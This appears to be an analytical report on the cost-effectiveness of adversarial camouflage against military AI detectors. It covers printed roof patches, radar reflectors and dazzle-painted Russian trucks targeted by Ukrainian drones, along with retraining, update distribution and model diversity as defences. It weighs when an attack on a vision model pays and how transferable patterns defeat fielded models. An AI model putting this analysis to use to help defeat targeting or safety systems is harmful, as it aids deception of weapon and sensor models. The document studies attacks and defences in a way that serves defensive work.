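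The printed patches interfered with locating the Jeep but did not hide it. In sample pictures from about 100 feet, two of the models detected two objects where there was one Jeep, so an operator who received that output would still have a reason to look.

The gap between the digital and physical results may make printing a working patch look harder than it is. For the digital test, the researchers pasted patches into the same datasets they had used to train the models. Outdoors, they changed the scenery as well as the patch, and two of the three models had no desert images in their training data. The trial also used only one vehicle and one drone photographer's equipment, so the 100-foot result may not hold for other vehicles or equipment.

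### Patterns the size of football fields

Whether a camera can resolve a pattern depends on how many pixels cover it:

pixels across the pattern = width of the pattern ÷ ground covered by one pixel

The decal of Shrestha and colleagues was a grid 256 cells wide but spanned only about 36 pixels in the image, so each pixel averaged about seven cells in each direction. With the same camera and lens, the width of ground covered by one pixel grows in proportion to distance, and the pattern has to grow with it. If a sheet one metre wide stops working at 100 feet, its replacement would have to be 13 metres wide at 1,300 feet and 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet.

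Zhang and colleagues compare their trial with an aircraft watching from 25,000 feet up and about 250 kilometres away, and infer that a deceiver would need patterns at least the size of football fields. By the proportional rule, a pattern would have to be eight kilometres wide to work against the drone's own camera at that distance, so their estimate makes sense only for a much sharper camera. A sharper camera lets the deceiver use a smaller pattern because it captures more detail of the pattern as well as of the truck.

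The viewing angle is harder for the deceiver to overcome. From that height and distance, the aircraft views the ground at an angle of less than two degrees, so a flat pattern, such as one painted on a field, shrinks to about 3 per cent of its depth and appears on camera as a thin line.

A pattern the size of an American football field would cover about 5,350 square metres. At a hypothetical $2 per square metre for paint and labour, it would cost nearly $11,000, slightly more than a decoy in the truck example. Like a decoy, it would protect one place, and it could not be moved. Zhang and colleagues consider such patterns feasible only for valuable targets that rarely move, and doubt that anyone would keep repainting one if the other side could find it within days.

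They also rule out roof patches for moving vehicles, but that conclusion is too broad where drones fly low. Du and colleagues' roof sheets still lowered a detector's scores when seen from a height of 60 metres (nearly 200 feet), about twice the height at which the Jeep patches failed. The two teams used different patterns, cameras and detectors, so neither height is a general limit.

A low-flying attack drone also starts its approach from further away. CSIS found that recognition software in Ukraine works at about one kilometre on average. At that distance, a pattern matched to the Jeep trial's camera would have to be 33 metres wide. The Jeep detectors could still find the vehicle from heights at which the pattern had blurred, so a drone might recognise a truck and lock on before its camera was close enough for the pattern to interfere.

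### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even an almost perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. They assume that the patch fools the model in 99 per cent of frames and that the camera records 30 frames per second. With s for the share of frames in which the patch works and r for the frame rate,

average time between correct detections = 1 / (r × (1 − s))

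which comes to 1 / (30 × 0.01), or 3.3 seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers about 55 metres in that time. The researchers think that a good tracking program could join such sightings into an accurate route.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on an assumption, given in an endnote, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. At 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture. Much of what makes a pattern succeed or fail, such as the drone's height, the angle and the light, changes over seconds or minutes. The white car that Du and colleagues filmed, for example, was much better hidden in shade than in sun.

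In a simple model of this, each outcome lasts L seconds before the next independent draw. The average time from the start of one spell of detection to the start of the next is then L / (1 − s). The table keeps the patch's success at 99 per cent of frames and changes only L.

| How long each outcome lasts | Average time between detections | Chance of escaping for one minute | Chance of escaping for ten minutes |
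|---|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 55% | 0.2% |
| 5 seconds | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 89% | 30% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 99% | 90% |

The model is right in one frame out of a hundred in every row, and correlation only bunches those frames together. If outcomes last five seconds, the model usually fails to recognize the truck for several minutes and then recognizes it in 150 consecutive frames, which may be long enough for a drone to lock on. This bunching greatly helps a truck that has to cross a watched road in one minute, but a truck that spends hours under observation will probably still be found.

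RAND's assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame doesn't always favour the side with the drones. Suppose the drones' software reports a vehicle only after detecting it in three frames in a row, to avoid false alarms. With independent errors, three correct detections in a row would take more than nine hours on average. If each outcome lasted five seconds, the wait would still be about eight minutes.

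The 50 per cent success rate in the truck example covers a truck's whole time under observation, so the pattern must have a much higher success rate per frame. To give a truck an even chance of escaping detection for one minute, it must work in 99.96 per cent of frames if each frame's outcome is independent, or in 94 per cent if each outcome lasts five seconds. An average detection score can't show whether a printed patch meets either threshold, because a steady low score and a few clear sightings can produce the same average.

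### A wargame without a patch

In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen simulated an air attack in the game *Command: Modern Operations* and got a much more alarming result. The blue side sent an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone to find targets at an airfield and F-35 fighters to bomb them. The red side defended the airfield with F-22s and ground-based air defences.

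In the game without an exploit, the drone detected its target in one second and the F-35s destroyed it in about six minutes without losing an aircraft. When the target carried an exploit, the drone took 358 seconds to detect it. The drone could not identify the target until about three nautical miles away, where the air defences shot the drone down. Blue lost four aircraft and abandoned the mission after about 31 minutes.

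Chen represented the exploit in this experiment by changing a detection coefficient from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, and assumed that textures or spotlights on the target would have this effect. There was no actual patch, so the defenders paid nothing to make or install one and did not have to test it against the drone's camera. The study therefore provides no evidence about m or the success rate, p.

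The simulated exploit also differs from the Jeep patches in RAND's trial, which worked only at close range. Like ordinary camouflage, it works at long range and fails when the drone comes close. A pattern on an airfield could be far larger than one on a Jeep, but Chen's game doesn't include the pattern's size.

The game is more useful for illustrating V, the value of a success. Deceiving an attacker about an airfield, which stays in one place, might save far more than hiding a truck. If a success were worth $100 million, a pattern that cost $1 million per use would still pay off if it worked more than once in a hundred attempts, so a high cost per use is a weak deterrent when the target is this valuable.

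### Field trials in 2026

More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how well printed patches work. *ARMOR* tested roof patches using largely the same attack, detector and street scene as Du and colleagues. A patch computed for a car detector lowered that detector's average confidence in the patched cars from 0.83 to 0.01.

The same patch was less reliable against a detector that the team had trained further on pictures of the street. Average confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the results ranged from near-certain detection to none. In a test with motion blur, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.23. A detector trained to resist patches kept a score of 0.75 in the test without blur. Each sheet would cost the deceiver the same to print in all these cases, but its effectiveness would vary widely.

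Shrestha and colleagues, whose printed decals had no detectable effect, also measured how much of a patch's simulated success came from its pattern by comparing it with a control sheet of the same size. None of four detectors did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the computed patch than with the control. In the truck example, 2.6 points are worth $2,600 per truck, or $2.6 million for 1,000 trucks. A deceiver who spent $5 million to find the pattern would therefore lose money compared with using any other sheet of that size.

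According to DARPA's page for *SABER*, a programme on securing battlefield AI, researchers have usually tested these attacks in simulation or in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. DARPA is now funding more realistic tests through SABER, which is meant to build a team that plays the attacker against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

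SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on four exercises with ground vehicles, then repeats the work with drones. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and the rest of the pipeline. The exercises could therefore show whether an attacker can reach the data stream, where repeating an exploit would take almost no extra effort.

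In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, since the ground vehicle has cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. DARPA answered that the team must consider effects on several sensors. It also plans to vary how much information it gives the team about the target systems, which would test RAND's finding that secrecy helps only a little.

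DARPA has apparently not published results yet, and may not for some time. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year SABER contract in May 2026 to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists another SABER contract that runs until 31 January 2028.

The contracts do give a rough idea of F, the discovery cost. Kitware's is worth $4 million, and the one that ends in 2028 is worth up to $3.9 million, both fairly close to the $5 million in the truck example. But the contracts also pay for evaluation work, and an army that paid its own engineers less might find an exploit more cheaply.

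### Why placement can cost more than materials

Metal corner reflectors are cheap, but the work of using them can be expensive. According to Zhang and colleagues, a reflector one foot wide can look as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres. But it sends the signal back only in certain directions, so hiding a vehicle from most angles takes several reflectors. Reflectors placed at the centre of each vehicle confused their detector, but had no effect when scattered at random.

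*SAIPAS* (2025), another simulation, calculates where to place reflectors when the deceiver doesn't know the direction of the radar. With one reflector visible from any direction, the calculated positions fooled the target model 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent for random positions that covered the same angles. Calculating the positions from only a few views, 90 degrees apart, reduced success to 37 per cent.

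A crew that puts reflectors only roughly in the right place could therefore lose most of the benefit. The crew needs training, a measured layout for each type of vehicle and time to check the result. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best positions for three reflectors and found that these were close to a single vehicle, so the crew cannot spread one set over a whole convoy.

### Attention and exposure

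A bright pattern that confuses a model may catch a person's eye. Reflectors have the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to prompt a human review or a check by a camera drone. In the truck example, a pattern that made a pilot ten percentage points more likely to spot and destroy a truck would carry a hidden cost of $10,000 on average, which alone would equal the price of a decoy.

Some designers try to make their patterns look natural so that they are less conspicuous. Shrestha and colleagues mention an aerial patch whose makers limited it to the colours and texture of rust, so that it looks like weathering. The restriction may make the patch harder to notice, but it also leaves the optimiser fewer ways to fool the model.

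Every use also gives the other side another chance to discover the exploit. Zhang and colleagues warn that an exploit may work only once if the other side notices it, because engineers can easily train a model against a known example. Even when a patterned sheet hides a truck from the model, the sheet remains visible to every other camera that passes over, and an enemy who captures the truck can photograph the pattern at leisure.

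Suppose a deceiver gains $50,000 by using the pattern on an ordinary truck, but each use carries a 1 per cent risk of exposure, which would lose him a later opportunity worth $10 million. Each use then costs him $100,000 in expected losses, twice what he gains. If he has only ordinary trucks to protect, he gains nothing by waiting, so the risk is no reason to hold back. The cost of exposure is therefore highest for a deceiver who also has something much more valuable to hide.

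### Which exploits are cheap to repeat?

The table compares what the deceiver must do for one more use, leaving aside attention and exposure. The comparisons with a $10,000 decoy are estimates because they rely partly on invented prices.

| Exploit | What one more use requires | Cost per use compared with a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered radio message | A changed setting or some computing time | Almost nothing |
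| Altered video on a shared server | Continued access to the network | Almost nothing after the break-in |
| Roof sheet against low-flying drones | Printing, fitting and replacement | Much lower |
| Radar reflectors | Several reflectors and careful placement | Lower parts cost, but possibly similar labour |
| Ground pattern against long-range cameras | Thousands of square metres of paint at each site | Similar or higher |

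A poor success rate for roof sheets could cost the deceiver far more than printing and upkeep do. If the sheets worked 13.3 per cent of the time, the highest rate consistent with the trial by Shrestha and colleagues, each would bring in $13,300 instead of $50,000. The deceiver would need 391 trucks to recover his $5 million. With 1,000 trucks he would make $7.8 million, compared with $40 million from decoys that worked half the time, even though each decoy costs 20 times as much as a sheet.

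## How long does an exploit keep working once it has been used?

A pattern that works on the first truck repays its discovery cost only if copies of it still work on many later trucks. When the deceiver adds trucks at a steady rate, the number of uses is

N = trucks protected per day × days before the exploit stops working

At ten trucks a day, the deceiver in the truck example recovers his $5 million on the eleventh day. If the pattern stops working after 50 uses, it has lasted five days and he loses $2.5 million.

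The deceiver can avoid this limit by preparing in secret. If he fits patterns to all 1,000 trucks and sends them out on one night, N is 1,000 even if the other side's engineers have a repair by morning. A short lifetime therefore most harms a deceiver who needs protection every day, such as an army running supply convoys.

### From a missed truck to a repaired model

An exploit keeps working until the fielding side notices that its model is failing, collects examples, retrains the model, tests it and distributes it. Zhang and colleagues group these steps into three stages. The time needed to notice a failure varies widely because it depends on luck, how often people check the model's work and whether statistics reveal a problem. Developing a fix takes days to weeks. Distributing it takes hours for a software update, but weeks if soldiers also have to learn new procedures.

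These are estimates, not measurements of how long it took to repair fielded models. The RAND team drew on the contest between radar devices and countermeasures in the Second World War, where the advantage went to the side that was quicker to recognise that a device had been defeated and replace it.

Noticing an exploit can be the slowest stage because a system that misses a truck produces no alert to investigate. David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that people can usually recognise an adversarial exploit, but that sensors which process data on board may not keep the original image. An attack drone that crashes without finding a target may also lose its recording.

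Suppose people review a random share c of all encounters between drones and trucks, and always recognise a patterned truck that the model missed. On average they find the first one after 1/c uses. The exploit then keeps working until the repair reaches the drones, so

N ≈ 1/c + trucks per day × days to repair

The table applies this to the truck example, with ten new trucks a day.

| Share of encounters reviewed | Time to repair | Average number of uses | Deceiver's profit |
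|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 days | 240 | $6.9 million |
| 10% | 14 days | 150 | $2.4 million |
| 1% | 3 days | 130 | $1.4 million |
| 10% | 3 days | 40 | Loss of $3.0 million |

During a two-week repair, the deceiver fits the pattern to another 140 trucks. This is more than the 102 he needs, so no amount of reviewing could make the pattern unprofitable. If the repair took three days, reviewing about 1.5 per cent of encounters would be enough to make it unprofitable.

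### Retraining a radar model

Zhang and colleagues repaired a detector by retraining it in their simulation of radar reflectors. This raised its mean average precision from 32 to 56 per cent, almost back to the 57 per cent it had reached without reflectors. To score well, the detector had to draw an accurate box around each vehicle and tell ten military types apart.

The researchers calculated how a reflector would look on radar and added it to images they already had, so they needed no real reflectors. Engineers who understand a trick may therefore be able to correct a model without first photographing thousands of examples.

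The team tested the retrained detector only on reflectors at the centre of each vehicle, where it had been trained to find them, so the result doesn't cover a deceiver who responds by moving them. They also didn't test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. Retraining can teach a model to use whatever remains visible of a vehicle, but it can't help when the whole vehicle is hidden.

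Even where retraining against a known exploit is easy, checking that the update has done no harm may take longer. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, warns in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026, reprinted from France 24) that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may start to flag similar shapes, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Engineers therefore have to test the new model on civilian traffic as well as on enemy trucks.

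### Getting the repair onto the drones

A repair, like an exploit, has a one-time cost that is spread over every copy. If retraining cost a hypothetical $200,000, that would be $20 per drone for a fleet of 10,000.

RAND's estimate of a few hours applies to weapons that engineers can update over a network. Drones in crates have no connection, and those at the front may have only a weak or jammed one. Someone has to unpack each drone, connect it to a computer, load the new file and check that the drone still works. If this takes ten minutes, ten technicians working eight hours a day would need about three weeks for 10,000 drones. The labour would cost a few dollars per drone, but in that time the deceiver could fit another 210 trucks.

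Several other things can slow the distribution of an update. Drones from different manufacturers need separate updates, and older computers may not run the new model. An army also has to stop the enemy from loading false updates, so it may require signed files and authorised technicians. Some units may prefer to keep software they know works, as happened with the patch for the Slammer worm.

Each attack drone flies only once, so an army can load the repaired model at the factory and use up the old drones. If it holds six weeks of stock and uses the oldest drones first, the exploit will keep working for six more weeks. If it sends the newest drones to the affected road first, the exploit could stop working there within days.

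The repair can also take effect before every drone has it. If a truck meets five drones on a journey and 20 per cent of the fleet has the new model, the truck has a 67 per cent chance of meeting at least one repaired drone. Updating a fifth of the drones could therefore remove much of the pattern's value on a busy road. It would help less on a quiet road, where a truck might meet only one drone and the chance would be 20 per cent.

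### Striped trucks on Ukraine's supply roads

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with black-and-white stripes began to circulate on social media. On 30 May, the military publication Defense Express reported on a striped KamAZ, a common Russian heavy truck, and the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media relayed the report. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), published two days later, also described painted Ural trucks. Some trucks had broad, fairly straight stripes, and others had a swirling, leaf-like design. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. On at least some trucks, crews seem to have brushed white paint over the standard dark green.

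The trucks had become more dangerous to drive. Ukrainian medium-range strikes quadrupled between February and May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a Telegraph article. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made drone whose recognition software was trained on thousands of hours of video showing Russian military vehicles. It uses Starlink satellites, which help it resist jamming and fly further. Vesti.bg puts its price at about $4,600, while RFE/RL gives $6,000.

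The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's range and course, but did not hide the ship. The stripes would have to affect a recognition model differently, because a truck's speed matters only after the model has recognised the truck.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model learns to associate colours, textures and patterns with labels. Green paint and the Russian "Z" symbol would be obvious cues for a Russian truck. If the model's training pictures contain no dazzle patterns, he said, they would certainly affect its performance. He added that developers deliberately keep military models narrow so that, for example, a model that recognises army buses doesn't mistake school buses for them. That narrowness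 could also make a model reject an army truck with unfamiliar paint.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, also thought the paint might work better than many people realised. He described the striped trucks as "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images the model learned from. But he expected any one design to have "a brief shelf life". The developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint again.

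Humphreys did not say how long this would take. If the thousands of images must be real photographs, collecting them could be slow while striped trucks are rare. Engineers could instead use a computer to add stripes to existing pictures, much as Zhang and colleagues added reflectors. The first stage of the repair cycle took almost no time, because the stripes are conspicuous and Russian bloggers published photographs of them. A computed patch that looked like rust might go unnoticed for much longer.

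### Doubts about the stripes

Many of the doubts concern parts of the weapon other than the AI. Newdick notes that the paint may not affect an infrared camera, especially at longer wavelengths, and that a human still helps make the critical decisions for many AI-assisted drones. A person would spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Marijan also thinks the paint would offer very little protection from a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging.

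The paint could still help if the model searches first and a person sees only what it flags. RFE/RL describes such a sequence for the Hornet. The operator chooses an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone attacks it. One operator may eventually oversee several drones this way and would have little time to look for trucks the software missed.

Ukrainian analysts quoted in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* were more dismissive. They argued that the original dazzle paint worked against optical rangefinders and only for large ships at long distances, so it made almost no sense against machine vision. This shows that the stripes would not work for the original reason, but it doesn't rule out De Cubber and Humphreys' view that the stripes might work because the model has not seen them before.

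### Claims from the two sides

*Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Army TV on 3 June that the paint "will not prevent us in any way" from burning Russian vehicles. He did not say how many striped trucks had been hit or missed, and he spoke only four days after the Defense Express report. His statement is best taken as a confident prediction by an officer with a reason to discourage the practice.

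A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence technology programme, was more guarded and would not discuss details. The spokesperson told RFE/RL that the Russians kept testing new camouflage and that Ukraine kept adapting to keep its operations effective. This is compatible with Kolesnyk's claim, since pilots might hit striped trucks easily while engineers prepare for drones that depend more on their software. It is also compatible with the paint having caused some trouble.

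Russian sources offer no better evidence. Russian military bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse drones, but one quoted by Modern Ghana thought they were unlikely to affect modern software and said only combat would show whether they worked. This doubt is still an opinion, but it is a little more credible than Kolesnyk's denial because it goes against the blogger's own side.

Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (July 2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article, is the most recent account. It reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptors to identify. A Brave1 spokesperson acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but said Ukraine was adapting faster. According to the article, any one pattern will give only a temporary advantage, because common patterns will eventually enter the training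 data. It gives no figures on how the painted trucks or drones fared.

The spread of the paint is weak evidence that it works. Commanders may have copied it because striped trucks survived, or because paint is cheap and they had no better protection. RFE/RL suggested that the swirling design might be a new stage after the zebra stripes, but Newdick had recorded both by 1 June. The two designs may have been separate experiments by different units rather than a response to a Ukrainian update.

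Measuring the effect would require comparing striped and ordinary trucks on the same roads and against the same drones. Vesti.bg reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. That figure does not separate striped trucks from others, and the first photographs of striped trucks appeared only at the end of the month.

Even a later count of the same size might not settle the question. Suppose one truck in ten had stripes. If the paint made no difference, about 13 of 130 destroyed trucks would be striped. If it halved the risk, about seven would be, and a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The monitors would also need to know how many striped trucks were on the road, which published strike videos can't show.

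### Unusual paint and computed patterns

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone computed the stripes. The two designs look like hand-painted experiments, and no one has reported that the Russians tested them on a captured Hornet. Striped paint is only a possible exploit without evidence that it has a repeatable effect on a model.

Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns would lose their effect in different ways. Unfamiliar paint works, if at all, because the model was trained on too few examples like it, so broader training should reduce the effect. Retraining may also defeat a computed pattern, but a deceiver who obtains the new weights can repeat the calculation to look for another.

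A publicly known trick can keep working if nobody corrects the affected models. Russian crews began placing old tyres on the wings of parked bombers around August 2023. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many image models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. After more than a year of publicity, some developers had evidently still not fixed the problem. But Moore was speaking about models in general, so her remark doesn't show that the tyres saved any bombers from Ukrainian weapons.

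### Use the exploit now or save it?

Regular use gives the other side more chances to discover an exploit, but waiting has a risk too, because the model may change before the deceiver has gained anything. Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled this choice for computer attacks in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). They call the chance that an exploit survives being used its stealth, and the chance that it survives a period in storage its persistence. Leaving aside their discount for delayed gains, an attacker should use it now if

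gain from using it now > (persistence − stealth) × value of still having it next period

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker puts at risk by using the exploit now instead of waiting. High stealth favours early use because the attacker gives up little, while high persistence favours waiting for higher stakes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a deceiver has already found a pattern that would earn him $1 million in an ordinary month. Each month there is a 5 per cent chance of a major offensive, during which the pattern would earn him $50 million. His best policy depends on the two survival rates.

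| Survives a month of use | Survives a month unused | Best policy | Average value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | Save it for an offensive | $57 million |
| 50% | 60% | Use it every month | $6.9 million |
| 97.5% | 98% | Use it every month | $138 million |

In the first case, using the pattern on ordinary convoys would reduce its value from $57 million to $6.9 million, so the deceiver saves it and leaves ordinary trucks unprotected. In the second, the fielding side changes its model so often that a stored pattern soon becomes useless. The deceiver has to use the pattern while it still works, and it is worth little more than the $5 million he spent to find it. Routine updates can therefore reduce the value of exploits that the fielding side hasn't noticed.

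Software flaws can last for years when their finders keep them secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. The average flaw stayed out of public knowledge for 6.9 years after its discovery. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 6 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile of this kind.

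If flaws disappear at a steady rate, a loss of a quarter in a year and a half means about 98 per cent survive each month, the figure in the table's first row. But the study mainly measures how long flaws remain undisclosed, which is close to persistence. It can't show how long a roof pattern would survive regular use in front of enemy cameras.

Image models may also change more completely than ordinary software. Programmers often leave old code alone for years, but retraining a model can change every weight, even if the engineers only wanted to add a new type of vehicle. Retraining might therefore break a stored exploit by accident. A deceiver can't safely assume that a pattern he tested last year still works, and each new test adds to his costs.

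Drones and satellites may also spot the preparations for a decisive day. To avoid fitting 1,000 roof sheets in advance, where they could be seen, crews might carry them rolled up and attach them just before departure. The crews would then have little time to correct mistakes, and the first large-scale use would also be the first real test against the enemy's current model.

### What if a new pattern costs less than retraining?

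Humphreys expects the Russians to change their paint each time Ukraine catches up. Who gains from this depends first on speed. If the deceiver introduces a new pattern at regular intervals and each one works until the repair arrives, then

share of time with a working pattern = repair time ÷ time between new patterns

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. With a two-week repair and a new pattern every four weeks, the deceiver is protected half the time. If the fielding side cuts its repair time to three days, his protection falls to about 11 per cent. If it still needs two weeks and he can change patterns every ten days, he always has one that works, whatever each side spends.

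AI agents could speed up the computing on both sides, but the deceiver would still have to refit the trucks, and the side whose military AI is being deceived would still have to notice the change and distribute the correction.

The cost of changing a deception grows with the number of vehicles to repaint, while the opponent can retrain a model once and copy it to every system. Suppose new stripes cost $50,000 to design and test and $300 per truck to paint, while retraining costs $200,000. Changing the stripes would cost $80,000 for 100 trucks and $350,000 for 1,000. Above 500 trucks, each round costs the deceiver more than it costs his opponent.

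A large fleet therefore lets the deceiver spread the cost of finding a pattern over many uses, but it also leaves him with more trucks to update when he has to replace that pattern. He could reduce this burden by using removable sheets or by repainting only the trucks on the most dangerous roads. He could also accept that some trucks will carry an outdated pattern.

An outdated design may be worse than none. Newdick suggests that developers could train drones to look for dazzle patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. In the truck example, if stripes made a truck five percentage points more likely to be destroyed after such an update, keeping them would cost the deceiver an average of $5,000 per truck. It would then make sense to spend another $300 on plain green paint.

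A deceiver who paints dazzle stripes on trucks might do better by varying them from truck to truck. A soldier with a brush can paint a different design each time at no extra cost, whereas a deceiver who relied on computed patterns might have to pay to find and test each one. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be for developers to overcome an endless supply of dazzle designs. Moore warned that programmers could spend a lot of time countering one trick and gain very little once the next appeared.

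This would matter only if each new design needed a new repair. A model trained on many kinds of stripes might recognise the next kind without one, and drones with good thermal cameras might not need repairs at all. The deceiver could then keep changing his paint cheaply but would gain nothing.

The side fielding the drones doesn't have to match its opponent's spending either. If it values each escaped truck at $100,000, a $200,000 update is worthwhile if it prevents more than two escapes. Paying for an update may still be a mistake if the stripes never fooled its drones. Marijan thinks the paint fits a war of attrition, in which forcing the other side to adapt is itself a small gain. Ukraine's scarcest resource may be the time of engineers who can retrain and test these models, and a few buckets of paint could take up some of that time even if the drones could still detect every striped truck.

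## Can reuse be made expensive again?

Repairing a model after every new pattern takes up the time of scarce engineers, so the fielding side has a reason to look for defences that work before anyone has seen the pattern. Each of them changes something in the rule for when an exploit pays:

N × (p × V − m) > F

The part in brackets is the deceiver's margin, which is his average gain from one more use after paying for it. In the truck example, the margin is $49,500. As long as it is positive, a deceiver with enough trucks can recover any discovery cost.

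### How many different models would it take?

The earlier calculation gave each model its own sector. Drones from several manufacturers may instead search the same road, and the deceiver can't know which will come. Suppose there are k equally common models with no flaws in common, and each truck meets one drone. A pattern computed for one model then works in only 1/k of encounters, so it pays when

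N × (p × V/k − m) > F

| Number of models | Average gain per truck | Profit from one pattern on 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $44.5 million |
| 2 | $25,000 | $19.5 million |
| 5 | $10,000 | $4.5 million |
| 10 | $5,000 | Loss of $0.5 million |

With five models, each pattern is still profitable, and a deceiver whose truck roofs had room for all five patterns could buy them all and make $22.5 million. With ten models, no pattern is profitable, because its expected gain of $5 million only equals the discovery cost, and printing costs another $500,000.

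The more drones each truck meets on the road, the fewer models are needed to make the pattern unprofitable. If each truck meets two drones, the pattern helps only when both run the model it was made for, and four models are enough. With five drones, two models are enough. This assumes that a drone running any other model always finds the truck.

Even ten models would not end the deception, because the deceiver could still make $40 million with $10,000 decoys that work half the time. He would do better to switch to those decoys as soon as the fleet had a second model, so that model costs him $4.5 million. It passes Mahnken's test if the fielding side can train, test and maintain it for less. The third to tenth models would cost him nothing more unless decoys also became more expensive.

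### Why shared flaws require more models

Let r be the share of its success rate that a pattern keeps on the other models. The average gain per truck becomes

p × V × (1/k + r × (k − 1)/k)

However many models the fielding side adds, this never falls below r × p × V.

| Success kept on other models | Models needed to make the pattern unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 8% | 31 |
| 10% | 91 |
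| 11% or more | No number is enough |

The universal layers of colour described earlier kept at least 43 per cent of their success on other networks. If truck patterns transferred that well, a varied fleet would reduce the deceiver's profit but not eliminate it.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) helps explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. It distinguishes two weaknesses. One comes from patterns in the training data that help a model classify images but are easy for an attacker to change. The other comes from places where a small change to the image abruptly raises one model's error. Models trained from different random starting weights tend to share only the weakness that comes from the data.

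Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, describes a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. A second classifier trained on the same photographs could easily learn the same false cue. Varying the classifiers' designs would not help much, since the fault is in the training photographs.

Truly different models therefore need different data, which is expensive for an army. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, note that developers can save money by adapting a public model to military pictures. The adaptation changes only a small part of the network, so an opponent who studies the public model may find weaknesses that remain in the military one. They recommend diverse models that engineers regularly modify or rebuild, but note that there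 is often only one "best" model for a set of data. An army that fields several models may have to accept that all but one will detect fewer targets.

Robust training can also work against diversity. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks computed on robustly trained models transferred better than those computed on ordinary ones. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between robust ones, even when their designs differed. Between robust classifiers, a simple attack transferred about as well as one designed to transfer. An army that hardened all its models this way might make each one harder to fool, but a successful attack might then work against more of them.

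### A different copy for every drone

The side fielding the AI could make thousands of slightly different copies of one model instead of a few separate models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, using small pictures of everyday objects and German road signs. An attacker searched for altered pictures that fooled his own copy, then tried them on somebody else's.

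When the team trained each copy separately with different random choices, between 5 and 27 per cent of successful attacks also worked on another copy. Their best alternative needed no further training and added a small component to the model, different in each copy, that drew the attacker's search towards weaknesses found only in that copy. With this component, between 0.5 and 9 per cent of attacks worked on another copy. It took up two kilobytes and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

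If every drone had its own copy and printed patterns behaved the same way, the deceiver would gain $250 per truck at a carry-over of 0.5 per cent, less than the cost of printing. At 9 per cent he would gain about $4,500 per truck, which would not recover $5 million over 1,000 trucks. At 27 per cent, the worst result for separate training, he would make a profit of $8 million.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The attackers could only submit pictures to their own copy and read its answers, and at least one of their methods shrank each change until it barely fooled that copy. A change that small can easily fail on a slightly different copy. A deceiver with the weights from a captured drone could compute a stronger pattern.

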